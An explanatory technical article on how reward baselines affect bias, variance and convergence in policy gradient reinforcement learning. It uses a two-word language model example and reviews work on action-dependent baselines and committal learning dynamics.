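# How reward baselines affect convergence and determinism in policy gradient learning

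## Policy gradients, baselines and the two values that can serve as one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward in future. Policy gradient methods are a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly, making an action more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one. A reward of 0.5 is good if most actions earn 0.1 and bad if most earn 1, so the algorithm needs a reference number to judge it against. This number is called the baseline, and the algorithm subtracts it from the reward before each update.

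### A choice between two words

Suppose a small language model has written "We had a" and must add one more word, either "wedding" or "party". Both make good English, but "wedding" earns a reward of 1 and "party" earns 0.5.

The situation in which the program acts is the state, here the text "We had a". A learning problem with a single state, in which each action gives its reward at once, is a bandit, after the slot machine. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In this example the policy keeps one adjustable score per word, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

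π(a) = exp(logit of a) / sum of exp(logit) over all actions

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so with two words they depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of zero gives each word a probability of 50%. A gap of 2.2 in favour of "wedding" gives it 90%, a gap of 4.6 gives 99%, and a gap of 6.9 gives 99.9%. No finite gap gives 100%, so a softmax policy becomes deterministic only in the limit as the gap grows without bound.

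Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is minus the sum of π(a) × ln π(a), which comes to 0.69 for an even split between two words, 0.33 for a 90/10 split and zero for a deterministic policy. Whether low entropy is desirable depends on the task. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, discusses a four-legged robot that must walk or jump depending on a distance reading. If the sensor is accurate, the robot's policy may as well be deterministic, but if the sensor is noisy, some randomness near the decision point keeps the robot from making the same wrong choice every time. For a writing assistant, the reason to keep some entropy is variety. If it only ever writes "wedding", it has maximised the reward but lost another acceptable word. This loss of variety is called mode collapse, and it happens when a policy puts nearly all its probability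 on a few of the acceptable outputs.

Four more quantities complete the vocabulary. The return is the total reward from a given moment until the end of the task, often with a discount on later rewards. In a bandit it is just the one reward. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s. The state value, V(s), is the expected return from the state under the current policy, averaged over its actions:

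V(s) = sum of π(a) × Q(s,a) over all actions

The advantage is Q(s,a) minus V(s), or an estimate of that difference from samples. If the policy chooses each word half the time, V is 0.75, so "wedding" has an advantage of +0.25 and "party" has −0.25. If the policy shifts to choosing "wedding" 90% of the time, V rises to 0.95 and the advantages become +0.05 and −0.45. The action values stay at 1 and 0.5 because in a bandit nothing happens after the action. In a longer task, Q also changes as the policy learns, because the return after an action depends on the policy's later actions.

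A learner seldom has exact values for V or Q, so it estimates them with a critic. The simplest critic for V in the example is one number, which moves a fraction of the way towards each new reward. An early baseline can therefore be far from the value it estimates. If the number starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way each time, it is 0.1 after a first "wedding", while the true value is 0.75. A critic for Q keeps one number per word and updates only the number for the most recent word. In large problems, a neural network replaces these numbers.

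### One update by hand

The basic sampled policy gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out in general form. For a softmax policy in a bandit, the update after one action is

new logits = old logits + α × (r − b) × (one-hot of the taken action − probabilities)

Here α is the step size, r the reward and b the baseline. The one-hot is a list with a 1 for the taken action and 0 for every other. The last bracket is the gradient of the log-probability of the taken action, so moving the logits in that direction makes the action more likely. The factor (r − b) scales the move and, when negative, reverses it, which makes the action less likely.

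Suppose the policy gives each word a probability of 50%, the step size is 1 (large, but convenient for arithmetic) and the sampled word is "party". The one-hot minus the probabilities is −0.5 for "wedding" and +0.5 for "party". With b = 0, the factor (r − b) is 0.5, so the "wedding" logit falls by 0.25 and the "party" logit rises by 0.25. The probability of "party" rises to 62%, although it is the worse word. With b = V = 0.75, the same sample and reward give a factor of −0.25, so the "wedding" logit rises by 0.125, the "party" logit falls by 0.125, and the probability of "party" drops from 50% to 44%.

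| Sampled word | Baseline | r − b | Change in "wedding" logit | New probability of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 73% |
| party | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 38% |
| wedding | V = 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.125 | 56% |
| party | V = 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.125 | 56% |

Each word is sampled half the time, so the average change in the "wedding" logit is +0.125 with either baseline, and only the spread around that average differs. The last two rows match exactly only because the split is even. At 90/10 with b = V, sampling "wedding" raises its logit by just 0.005, while sampling "party" raises the "wedding" logit by 0.405.

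With more than one state, a function with parameters computes the logits, and the chain rule extends the same expression to those parameters. In Santana's robot exercise, the logit for jumping is w × x plus an offset, where x is the sensor reading. With w = 1, an offset of −2 and a reading of 3, the robot jumps with probability 0.73. If it jumps and earns a reward of 1, then with a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, w increases by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.73) × 3, or about 0.08. A neural network is updated the same way but has many more parameters. Because states share those parameters, an update after one state also shifts the policy in others.

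### Two variants: the natural policy gradient and PPO

The natural policy gradient rescales the REINFORCE gradient according to how strongly each change in the parameters alters the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy the result is short. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, write it as a change to the taken action's logit alone, up to a constant that shifts all logits equally:

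new logit of a = old logit of a + α × (r − b) / π(a)

Dividing by the probability compensates for how rarely the policy samples an action. On average, the natural gradient widens the gap between "wedding" and "party" by 0.5 × α per step, whatever the current probabilities. REINFORCE widens it by 0.25 × α at an even split but by only 0.01 × α once "wedding" has reached 99%, so it slows sharply as the policy nears certainty. However, the rescaling also means that a single rare sample can change the policy drastically. Suppose "party" has a probability of 10% and is sampled once, with a step size of 1. With b = 0, REINFORCE raises its probability to 21% and the natural gradient raises it to 94%. With b = V, the natural gradient cuts it to about 0.1%. The baseline therefore matters much more under the natural gradient, and much of the theory about baselines and convergence concerns this variant.

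Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples, where REINFORCE takes one. Its objective multiplies each sampled action's advantage by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once the ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction that increases this product, clipping removes any gain from moving it further. Clipping restrains how far the policy moves within one batch, but it does not limit how far the policy can move over many batches.

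PPO normally uses a learned critic's estimate of V as its baseline. For language models, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action, so V is the expected reward on that prompt. GRPO, a common variant of PPO, replaces the critic with a group-mean baseline, which is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

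### The value of the state or the value of the action

Both V(s) and Q(s,a) are expected returns, and either could stand in the place of b. They make very different baselines.

The sign of the update depends on whether the sampled reward is above or below the baseline, which is the policy's average reward if we use V(s) and the expected reward of the sampled action if we use Q(s,a). If the critic is exact and the policy chooses "wedding" 90% of the time and "party" 10%, a sample of "party" earns 0.5, which is 0.45 below V = 0.95, so the update makes "party" less likely. A sample of "wedding" earns 1, which is 0.05 above V, so the update makes "wedding" more likely. With Q as the baseline, both rewards equal their expected values, and neither sample changes the policy.

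The difference persists until the end of training. The value of "wedding" exceeds V by 0.5 × (1 − p), where p is the word's current probability. That gap shrinks as p rises but stays positive for every p below 1, so with V as the baseline the policy never settles on a mixture of the two words. With an exact Q as the baseline and fixed rewards, the policy stays at any mixture, including the one it started from. A Q baseline changes the policy only while the critic's estimate is wrong or when the reward is noisy. The action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), an update signal that subtracts the taken action's value with no correction term, relies on this property.

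Policy gradient code often uses the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q stands in for the reward and V is the baseline. This is easy to confuse with using Q as the baseline, which means computing r − Q(s,a). The usual proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged requires that the baseline not depend on the action taken, so it applies to V(s) but generally not to Q(s,a).

### Where baselines came from

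Reward baselines were in use before they were called baselines. Williams credits the practice, under the name reinforcement comparison, to Sutton's 1984 dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. The learner keeps a running estimate of the reward it can expect and compares each new reward with that estimate. The estimate is often an exponential average, which gives recent rewards more weight. Sutton tried a number of algorithms on simple tasks with two possible outputs, and by Williams's account REINFORCE with reinforcement comparison outperformed all the others.

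Williams gave the subtracted term its present name when he called it the "reinforcement baseline". It is the "offset" in REINFORCE, which stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". He proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output. The theorem covers a baseline of zero as well as a running average, so, as he acknowledged, it gives no grounds for preferring one to another. He based his case for an adaptive baseline on simulations, in which it could greatly speed up learning and sometimes changed the qualitative outcome too. He also discussed choosing the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, and reported that Peter Dayan had tested this in 1990 and found only a slight gain in speed over using the mean reward.

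Variance reduction nevertheless became the standard justification for baselines. By the theorem, every permissible baseline gives the same average update, so the obvious thing left to improve was the variance. Chung and colleagues found that variance reduction had been the main motivation for many of the papers on baselines, and that hardly anyone had studied how else a baseline affects learning. Few researchers had followed up Williams's remark about qualitative differences.

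Someone choosing a baseline, or trying to work out why a policy lost its variety, needs to know more than how widely single updates scatter around their average. It also matters whether that average is still the gradient of expected reward, whether a run of unlucky samples can leave the policy stuck on "party", and how much probability "party" will have left at the end if learning goes well. A baseline can do well on one of these and badly on another. With b = 0, the average update in the table correctly points towards "wedding", but a training run follows its own samples, and each sample of "party" makes "party" more likely.

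## Checking a baseline for bias and variance

A baseline is biased if it shifts the average update away from the gradient of expected reward. An unbiased baseline can still be a poor choice if the updates have high variance, meaning that they scatter widely around the correct average.

Bias and variance are easy to compute for the choice between "wedding" and "party". Suppose the policy currently gives "wedding" a probability of 90%. The "party" logit is fixed at zero, so the only parameter is the "wedding" logit, θ. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is then 0.1 for "wedding" (1 minus its probability) and −0.9 for "party" (minus the probability of "wedding"). With no baseline, each sample contributes its reward times this gradient, which is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for "wedding" and 0.5 × (−0.9) = −0.45 for "party". The average contribution is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, which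 is the true gradient of expected reward. With any unbiased baseline, the average must still be 0.045.

### Baselines that depend only on the state

Subtracting b(s) from the reward subtracts b(s) × ∇log π(a|s) from the update, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The average of that product over the policy's actions is

sum of π(a|s) × ∇log π(a|s) × b(s) = b(s) × sum of ∇π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

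In the first step, the probability cancels because ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π, and b(s) moves outside the sum because it is the same for every action. The second step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for any parameters, and a constant has zero gradient. In the example, the average gradient of the log-probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0, so any value of b adds nothing on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same proof line by line and notes that an integral replaces the sum for continuous actions.

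The proof doesn't require b(s) to be accurate, so a badly trained critic for V may add noise when used as a baseline, but it adds no bias. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) also allows the baseline to be random, provided that it is independent of the sampled action for a given state. A baseline computed from the sampled action or its reward generally fails this condition, although a group mean that includes the current answer's own reward only shrinks the average update by a constant factor.

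Choi and colleagues use a critic that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The activations from writing an answer depend on that answer, so using them to compute its baseline would violate this condition. To avoid this, they sample two answers per prompt and compute each answer's baseline from the other's activations.

The proof covers a critic only where the learner subtracts its estimate. In tasks with many steps, the learner often also adds up real rewards for only k steps and uses the same critic's estimate for the rest of the return. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) points out that this biases the gradient unless the critic is exact, whereas the full return gives an unbiased gradient with any critic. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO implementations commonly use, blends the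 estimates for different values of k, which adds some bias but reduces noise. Errors in a value network can therefore bias PPO even though V is a permissible baseline.

### What goes missing when the baseline depends on the action

If the baseline is b(s,a), it differs from action to action and has to stay inside the sum:

sum of π(a|s) × ∇log π(a|s) × b(s,a) = sum of ∇π(a|s) × b(s,a) = ∇(the policy's average of b(s,a))

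The gradient on the right acts only on the probabilities, with the values of b held fixed. This term is generally not zero, because shifting probability towards actions with a high b raises the average of b. A learner that subtracts b(s,a) and does nothing else follows the true gradient minus this term.

With b = Q(s,a), the term becomes the sum of ∇π(a|s) × Q(s,a). By the policy gradient theorem, averaging this sum over the states that the policy visits gives the gradient of expected return. Subtracting the baseline term therefore leaves an expected update of zero, whatever the current probabilities are. This is why an exact Q baseline left the choice between the two words unchanged. Noise in the rewards makes single updates non-zero, but the updates for each word still average zero.

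Errors in the critic can push the policy towards the worse word, as well as stop it from learning. Suppose the critic estimates 0.9 for "wedding" and 0.3 for "party". Both estimates are too low, and the gap between them is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The missing term is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.054, which exceeds the true gradient of 0.045. The expected update is therefore −0.009, and the policy drifts towards "party". The direction depends only on which word's value the critic underestimates more. ACTDE subtracts the action value without correcting for the missing term, so its final policy depends on how the critic's errors shrink during training.

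### Adding the missing term back

Most of the literature on "action-dependent baselines" concerns a different algorithm, which restores the missing term:

update = (r − b(s,a)) × ∇log π(a|s) + ∇(the policy's average of b(s,a))

The expected update is again the true gradient for any b that the learner fixes before sampling. With the faulty critic above, the first part averages −0.009, the second part is 0.054, and the sum is 0.045. This technique, which statisticians call a control variate, subtracts a quantity that varies along with the noisy one, then adds back its known average. The learner can compute the second part without collecting more rewards, because that part depends only on the critic's estimates and the policy's probabilities.

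Readers of a paper or codebase that mentions an "action-dependent baseline" should therefore check for this second term. The learner still optimizes expected reward if the term is included, but not if it is missing, even when the two versions have the same critic and differ by one line of code.

With a handful of discrete actions, the policy's average of b is a short sum. The average is harder to compute in robot control, where an action is usually a list of continuous motor commands drawn from a Gaussian distribution. *Q-Prop* (Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016) replaces the critic with its first-order Taylor expansion, a linear approximation around the policy's mean action. The average of a linear function is its value at the mean, so the correction is the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the mean action. Because critic errors cause no bias here, Gu and colleagues could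 train the critic on data from earlier policies that would otherwise go unused. They reported needing far fewer samples than trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update moves the policy.

In *Action-dependent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2017) allowed b to be any smooth function, including a neural network, rather than only a linear one. They write the sampled action as a function of the policy's parameters and a random draw, for instance the mean plus the standard deviation times noise. By the chain rule, the correction is the effect of the parameters on the action times the effect of the action on b, averaged over the noise. On Humanoid, a simulated body learning to walk, PPO reached an average reward of 2,207 after 10 million steps with the usual value baseline and 3,847 with their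 best neural-network baseline. Both figures are averages over only three random seeds. On a second task, standing up, one quadratic variant scored 117,962, below the value baseline's 128,765, although Liu and colleagues wrote that all their variants consistently beat the value baseline.

A third method needs no correction. In many robot policies, the commands to different joints are independent given the state. The gradient then splits into one part per joint, and the baseline for the knee can depend on the command sampled for the hip without violating the independence condition. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) develops this idea. The method doesn't help in the word example, where the action has only one component.

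### The baseline with the least variance

Among the baselines that depend only on the state, one gives the smallest variance, and it is usually not V. To find it, write g for ∇log π(a|s), so that the update from one sample is (r − b) × g. If there are many parameters, g is a vector, and the variance here means the sum of the variances of its components. The variance equals the average squared length of the update minus the squared length of the average update. The average update does not depend on b, so only the first quantity matters:

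E[(r − b)²‖g‖²] = E[r²‖g‖²] − 2b × E[r‖g‖²] + b² × E[‖g‖²]

This is a parabola in b, and its lowest point is at

b* = E[r‖g‖²] / E[‖g‖²]

The result is an average of the rewards, with each action weighted by its probability times the squared length of its gradient. For "wedding" this weight is 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009, and for "party" it is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. "Party" gets nine times the weight even though it is sampled a ninth as often, because each sample of it moves the parameter much further. The baseline is (0.009 × 1 + 0.081 × 0.5) / 0.09 = 0.55.

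Peter Dayan had found the two-action version in 1990. It weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action, here 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recovered Dayan's formula from a more general condition, and Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general formula for tasks with many states. Greensmith and colleagues also showed what any other baseline costs. For a single state, the extra variance is E[‖g‖²] × (b − b*)². In the example E[‖g‖²] is 0.09, which gives 0.09 × 0.55² = 0.027 with no baseline and 0.09 × 0.4² = 0.014 with b = V = 0.95. Computing the variances directly from the single updates gives the same figures:

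| Baseline | Update after "wedding" | Update after "party" | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.450 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| V = 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| b* = 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Q, uncorrected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, corrected | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |

The two rows for Q show why variance alone is a poor test. Uncorrected Q has zero variance because it makes no updates, so someone who logs only the gradient noise couldn't distinguish it from the two learners that work correctly and also have zero variance.

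A variance of 0.014 matters here because the average update is also small. With b = V, a learner has to average about 7 samples before the standard deviation of their mean falls to the size of the gradient. With no baseline, it needs about 13. b* has zero variance here only because there are two actions and the rewards are fixed. A single number can make two updates equal, but generally not three or more.

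Why does V usually lie above b*? Chung and colleagues write the difference as

V − b* = −Cov(r, ‖g‖²) / E[‖g‖²]

which follows from splitting E[r‖g‖²] into V × E[‖g‖²] plus the covariance. As a policy learns, its high-reward actions become likely, and the log-probability gradient of a likely action is short. High rewards then go with short gradients, the covariance is negative and V is the higher of the two. In the example the covariance is −0.036, and dividing by 0.09 gives the gap of 0.4. At an even split, V and b* are both 0.75. If the policy instead prefers "party" 90% of the time, the order reverses, with V at 0.55 and b* at 0.95. So V lies above b* once the policy has learned to favour the better actions, but often not before.

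V is a popular baseline, but it isn't guaranteed to reduce variance and can even increase it. Suppose "party" earned 0.2 instead of 0.5. V would then be 0.92 and b* would be 0.28, which is much closer to zero than to V. The variance would be 0.037 with b = V and 0.007 with no baseline (b = 0).

This point still causes confusion. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls V the variance-minimising choice, and *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) credits Weaver and Tao with showing that the best constant baseline is the average return. V minimises the average of (r − b)², which is similar to the variance of the updates but leaves out the gradient. In the example, that average is 0.02 with b = V and 0.18 with b = 0.55, even though b = 0.55 gives steadier updates.

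Weaver and Tao proved that, in a continuing task with one constant baseline for all states, the best constant approaches the average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. Near that limit, rewards from the distant future dominate the return, and these hardly depend on the current action, so the return's covariance with the gradient fades. In their three-state test problem, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 and very close to the average reward at 0.99. The theorem does not apply to a bandit, which has no future rewards.

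Researchers who train language models have derived the correct formula more than once. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) notes that the mean reward is widely used but not optimal. *KL for a KL* (2026) derives b* for a single token but uses the value function V in practice. V is more practical because estimating it requires only rewards. Estimating b* requires the squared length of each sample's gradient, and training code normally computes only the gradient of a whole batch. Greensmith and colleagues add that the average value is a good choice when returns and squared gradient lengths are nearly independent. That may be a fair approximation in a large network, but it is clearly false for the two words.

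You also can't tell from the variance whether a baseline is above or below b*. A baseline of 0.15 has the same variance as V = 0.95, since both are 0.4 away from b* = 0.55, but Chung and colleagues found that such pairs can lead to very different learning.

### What was behind the gains from action-dependent baselines

A corrected Q baseline looks like the best choice in the table. Its exact version removes all the noise and, unlike b*, would still do so with three or even thirty words. By 2018, several groups had reported large gains from corrected baselines in robot control. Tucker and colleagues measured how much variance these baselines could remove, then investigated where the gains had come from.

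The variance of the gradient estimate can be split into three parts, which come from visiting only some of the states, sampling only one action in each state, and seeing only one continuation of the episode after that action. The baseline affects only the part from sampling actions. Using the exact Q as the baseline, corrected for bias, reduces that part to zero. Using V usually makes it small, so Q can improve on V only by removing what remains.

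The word example has one state and fixed rewards, so all its variance is in the action part, and it overstates the benefit of the Q baseline. Random reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225 to the variance whatever the baseline. The total is then 0.037 with V and 0.0225 with corrected Q, still a useful reduction of 39%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the totals are 0.374 and 0.36, and the reduction is about 4%.

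Tucker and colleagues first measured the three parts in a task simple enough for nearly exact calculation, steering a point across a plane to a target in 100 steps. Without a baseline, the action part was by far the largest. Using V as the baseline removed most of it. The remainder was much smaller than the noise from the rest of the episode, so even a perfect Q baseline would have made little difference to the total variance.

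They then trained policies with TRPO on Humanoid and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and estimated the same three parts as training went on. With full discounted returns, the noise from the rest of the episode again dominated. With GAE that noise shrank, and an exact action-dependent baseline would have lowered the total variance. But a learner has to estimate its baseline, and learned baselines left about the same variance with or without the action, much more than the exact versions did. With GAE, that variance matched the variance with no additional baseline. Error in fitting the baseline added far more noise than leaving out the action did.

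This did not explain why the published methods learned faster. Tucker and colleagues examined the code released by the methods' developers and found a different explanation for each method.

Q-Prop's code rescaled the term (r − b) by its standard deviation in each batch, a common way to keep update sizes steady, but left the correction term at its original scale, so the two terms no longer cancelled properly. With the faulty critic's estimates of 0.9 and 0.3, halving the first term changes the average update from 0.045 to −0.0045 + 0.054 = 0.0495. Removing the first term would make it 0.054, the gradient of the critic's estimates rather than of the reward. The bias is proportional to the critic's error, so with a good critic, unequal weights can reduce noise while adding little bias. *Interpolated Policy Gradient* (2017), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, had deliberately proposed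 such weights, accepting bias to reduce variance. When Tucker and colleagues rescaled both terms equally, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid over ten random seeds, while the biased original beat both. On CartPole, a simple balancing task with discrete actions, the three hardly differed.

Liu and colleagues reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude on some tasks. Tucker and colleagues traced these large reductions to a poorly trained value function. GAE centres the advantages around zero only if the value estimate is accurate, so with a bad estimate almost any additional baseline will help. Tucker and colleagues added a baseline that depended only on the state, and it reduced the variance by a comparable amount.

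The code for the Stein method also fitted the baseline to each batch before using it on that batch. This makes the baseline depend on the sampled actions and rewards, which breaks the independence condition. A flexible enough network could memorise every reward in the batch, making r − b zero for every sample. Liu and colleagues had acknowledged this bias, called it small, and noted that fitting on the previous batch would avoid it. When Tucker and colleagues updated the policy before the baseline, action-dependent and state-only baselines performed equally well. The biased version performed best on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah.

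The audit also covered LAX, a method by Grathwohl and colleagues. In its robot-control experiments, the code measured the variance of an estimator that neither of the compared methods used, and a bug gave LAX a different advantage estimate from the method it was compared with. With both problems fixed, LAX did no better than a state-only baseline on a pendulum-balancing task. The audit did not cover factorised baselines because their code was not available at the time.

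Since most of the avoidable noise came from badly fitted value functions, Tucker and colleagues tried to improve the fit. Episodes in these benchmarks end after at most 1,000 steps, but the usual value network isn't given the number of steps remaining. They had the network output an average reward per step and an offset, and multiplied the average by the discounted time remaining. With a discount factor of 0.99, this multiplier is about 100 early in an episode and 9.6 with ten steps to go. The change adds no bias when the estimate is used as a baseline, and it outperformed both TRPO and the unbiased action-dependent baseline on HalfCheetah, Humanoid and the walking task Walker2d, with five seeds each.

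Nothing published since has overturned these findings, though there has been little testing on other kinds of task. *Shrinking the Variance* cites them as evidence that simple state-only baselines can match or beat complicated ones when the value function fits well. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) still presents the Stein construction as a way to lower variance without bias. The two positions are compatible, because Tucker and colleagues disputed how much a learned version of the corrected estimator gains and whether the published code implemented that estimator, but did not dispute its mathematics.

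Their measurements come from robot control, where one motor command out of a thousand rarely decides the outcome. They expected action-dependent baselines to help more in tasks where a single action can be decisive, such as walking along the edge of a cliff. Training a language model on whole answers looks like an extreme case of this. If the answer is one action and an automatic checker always gives the same answer the same reward, nothing random happens after the action, and a corrected Q baseline could remove all the noise for a given prompt. But the correction term requires the average of b over every answer the model might write. For two words that is a sum of two terms, but for whole answers the sum is far too long to compute, and estimating it from samples brings back some of the noise the baseline was meant to remove.

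## Recognising when a baseline can trap learning on a worse action

Bias and variance describe one update from a fixed policy. In training, each update also changes which actions the policy samples next. With some baselines, this feedback can leave the policy stuck on a worse action, even though every update is correct on average.

### How a low baseline reinforces whatever came first

The policy again chooses between "wedding" (reward 1) and "party" (reward 0.5), starting from an even split, with a step size of 1 and b = 0. The baseline is below both rewards, so sampling "party" once makes it more likely than "wedding", and sampling it again raises its probability further. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. The table shows a run that happens to sample only "party".

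| Samples of "party" so far | REINFORCE, b = 0 | Natural gradient, b = 0 | REINFORCE, b = V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 44% |
| 2 | 71% | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 76% | 91% | 27% |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 18% |

A policy that stayed at an even split would sample "party" four times in a row with a probability of 6%. With b = 0, the learning updates raise this to 17% under REINFORCE and 28% under the natural gradient. With b = V, they lower it to 2%, because each sample of "party" makes the next one less likely.

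Under the natural gradient with b = 0, there is about a 24% chance of sampling "party" at every step for ever. The natural gradient divides by the action's probability, so each sample of "party" adds at least 0.5 to its logit, however likely it already is, and shrinks the probability of "wedding" by a roughly constant factor. REINFORCE updates get smaller as the sampled action's probability approaches 1, so the chance of sampling only "party" is about 0.6% after 100 samples and tends to zero. The convergence theorems depend on the committal rate, which is how fast an action's probability approaches 1 when that action is sampled repeatedly.

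A higher baseline reverses the feedback. With b between 0.5 and 1, every sample raises the probability of "wedding", because the reward for "wedding" is above the baseline and the reward for "party" is below it. With b above 1, any sampled word loses probability, even "wedding". Chung and colleagues call this non-committal behaviour. It keeps the entropy high for longer and makes the policy less likely to get stuck, but it can also slow convergence.

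### Runs that fail although the average update is right

Chung and colleagues studied the simplest case with two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0. The policy has a single logit, θ, and picks the better action with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the two-action form of softmax, 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). They used the natural gradient and a constant baseline of −1, which is below both rewards. Sampling the better action raises θ by 2α / p, and sampling the worse one lowers it by α / (1 − p). The average change is

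p × 2α / p − (1 − p) × α / (1 − p) = α

so it favours the better action by the same amount at every policy. They nevertheless found that some runs ended on the worse action. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% did so, with the share rising as the step size grew. Larger steps also made the policy settle sooner, whichever action it settled on.

The average update does not reveal these failures. It stays at α as p approaches zero because the better action's update, 2α / p, grows without bound, but a failing run stops sampling that action and so no longer receives the update that would correct it.

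Chung and colleagues derived a lower bound on the probability of choosing the worse action for ever. After t such choices in a row, θ has fallen by at least α|b|t from its starting value θ₀, because dividing by 1 − p only enlarges each step. Since σ(x) is less than exp(x), the next choice is again the worse action with a probability of at least 1 − exp(θ₀ − α|b|t). These probabilities approach 1 so quickly that their infinite product stays above zero. For θ₀ ≤ 0 and b < 0, the published bound is

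P(worse action for ever) ≥ (1 − exp(θ₀)) × (1 − exp(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

Suppose b = −1 and θ₀ = −1, so the policy starts with a 27% chance of picking the better action. At a step size of 0.1, the formula gives 0.632 × 0.667^10, or about 1.1%. At a step size of 1, it gives 0.632 × 0.865, or about 55%.

The published derivation contains a slip. It replaces a sum over steps 1, 2, 3 and so on with an integral that starts at 1. The terms of the sum decrease, so the integral has to start at 0 to be at least as large as the sum. The corrected bound is (1 − exp(θ₀))^(1 + 1/(α|b|)), which is weaker. Multiplying out the actual probabilities step by step shows that the published figures are nevertheless true lower bounds in these two cases:

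| Step size | Published bound | Corrected bound | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 55% | 40% | 64% |

The qualitative result still holds after the correction, because both bounds are positive for every θ₀ below zero. A policy that initially favours the better action can also get trapped, because a few unlucky samples can move θ below zero, where the same argument applies.

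With these rewards, any constant baseline between 0 and 1 prevents the failure because both possible updates then raise θ. To separate the effect of variance from that of a low baseline, Chung and colleagues shifted the minimum-variance baseline, here 1 − p, by ε. Shifts of +ε and −ε give the same variance, but they proved that the outcome of a large shift depends on its sign. If ε is below −1, the policy can converge to the worse action. If ε is 1 or more, θ eventually exceeds any threshold, though it may fall back afterwards. If ε is between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the better action.

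Even within that safe range, a low baseline can make a run lose nearly all its progress in one step. Suppose p has reached 99%, the step size is 0.1 and ε = −0.5. One sample of the worse action then lowers θ by 4.9 and cuts p to 42%, whereas with ε = +0.5 the same sample raises θ by 5.1. The run with the low baseline still recovers, because sampling either action raises θ whenever p is below 50%.

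### Equal variance with three actions

Chung and colleagues' best-known experiment has three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The logits start at 0, 3 and 5, so the policy initially chooses these actions with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, picking the worst one most often. They trained the policy using the natural gradient with a step size of 0.025 and four baselines: the minimum-variance baseline b*, b* − 0.5, b* + 0.5 and V.

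A policy that has nearly settled on the 0.7 action, with probabilities of 2%, 97% and 1%, shows why the results differ. Under the natural gradient, b* weights each reward by one over the action's probability, so rare actions count most. The 0 action is the rarest, which pulls b* down to 0.34. The third column below gives the change in the 0.7 action's logit when the policy samples that action. The last column gives the outcomes Chung and colleagues reported over 40 runs per baseline.

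| Baseline | Value at this policy | Change in logit | Outcome of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| b* − 0.5 | −0.16 | +0.022 | many ended on a worse action |
| b* | 0.34 | +0.009 | some ended on a worse action |
| V | 0.699 | +0.00003 | all reached the best action, slowly |
| b* + 0.5 | 0.84 | −0.004 | all reached the best action |

The baselines b* − 0.5 and b* + 0.5 have equal variance but push this policy in opposite directions. V avoids the trap differently, because it rises towards 0.7 as the policy comes to favour the 0.7 action. That action's advantage over the baseline then nearly vanishes, so further samples hardly reinforce it. A rare sample of the best action still exceeds V by 0.3, and the natural gradient multiplies that difference by 50.

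Whether a baseline traps learning on a worse action depends heavily on the initial policy. With initial logits of 0, 3 and 3, Chung and colleagues saw the same pattern but fewer failures. When all actions started equally likely, b* and V both did very well, while b* − 0.5 still left some runs on a worse action. Chung and colleagues also noted that smaller step sizes weaken the effect.

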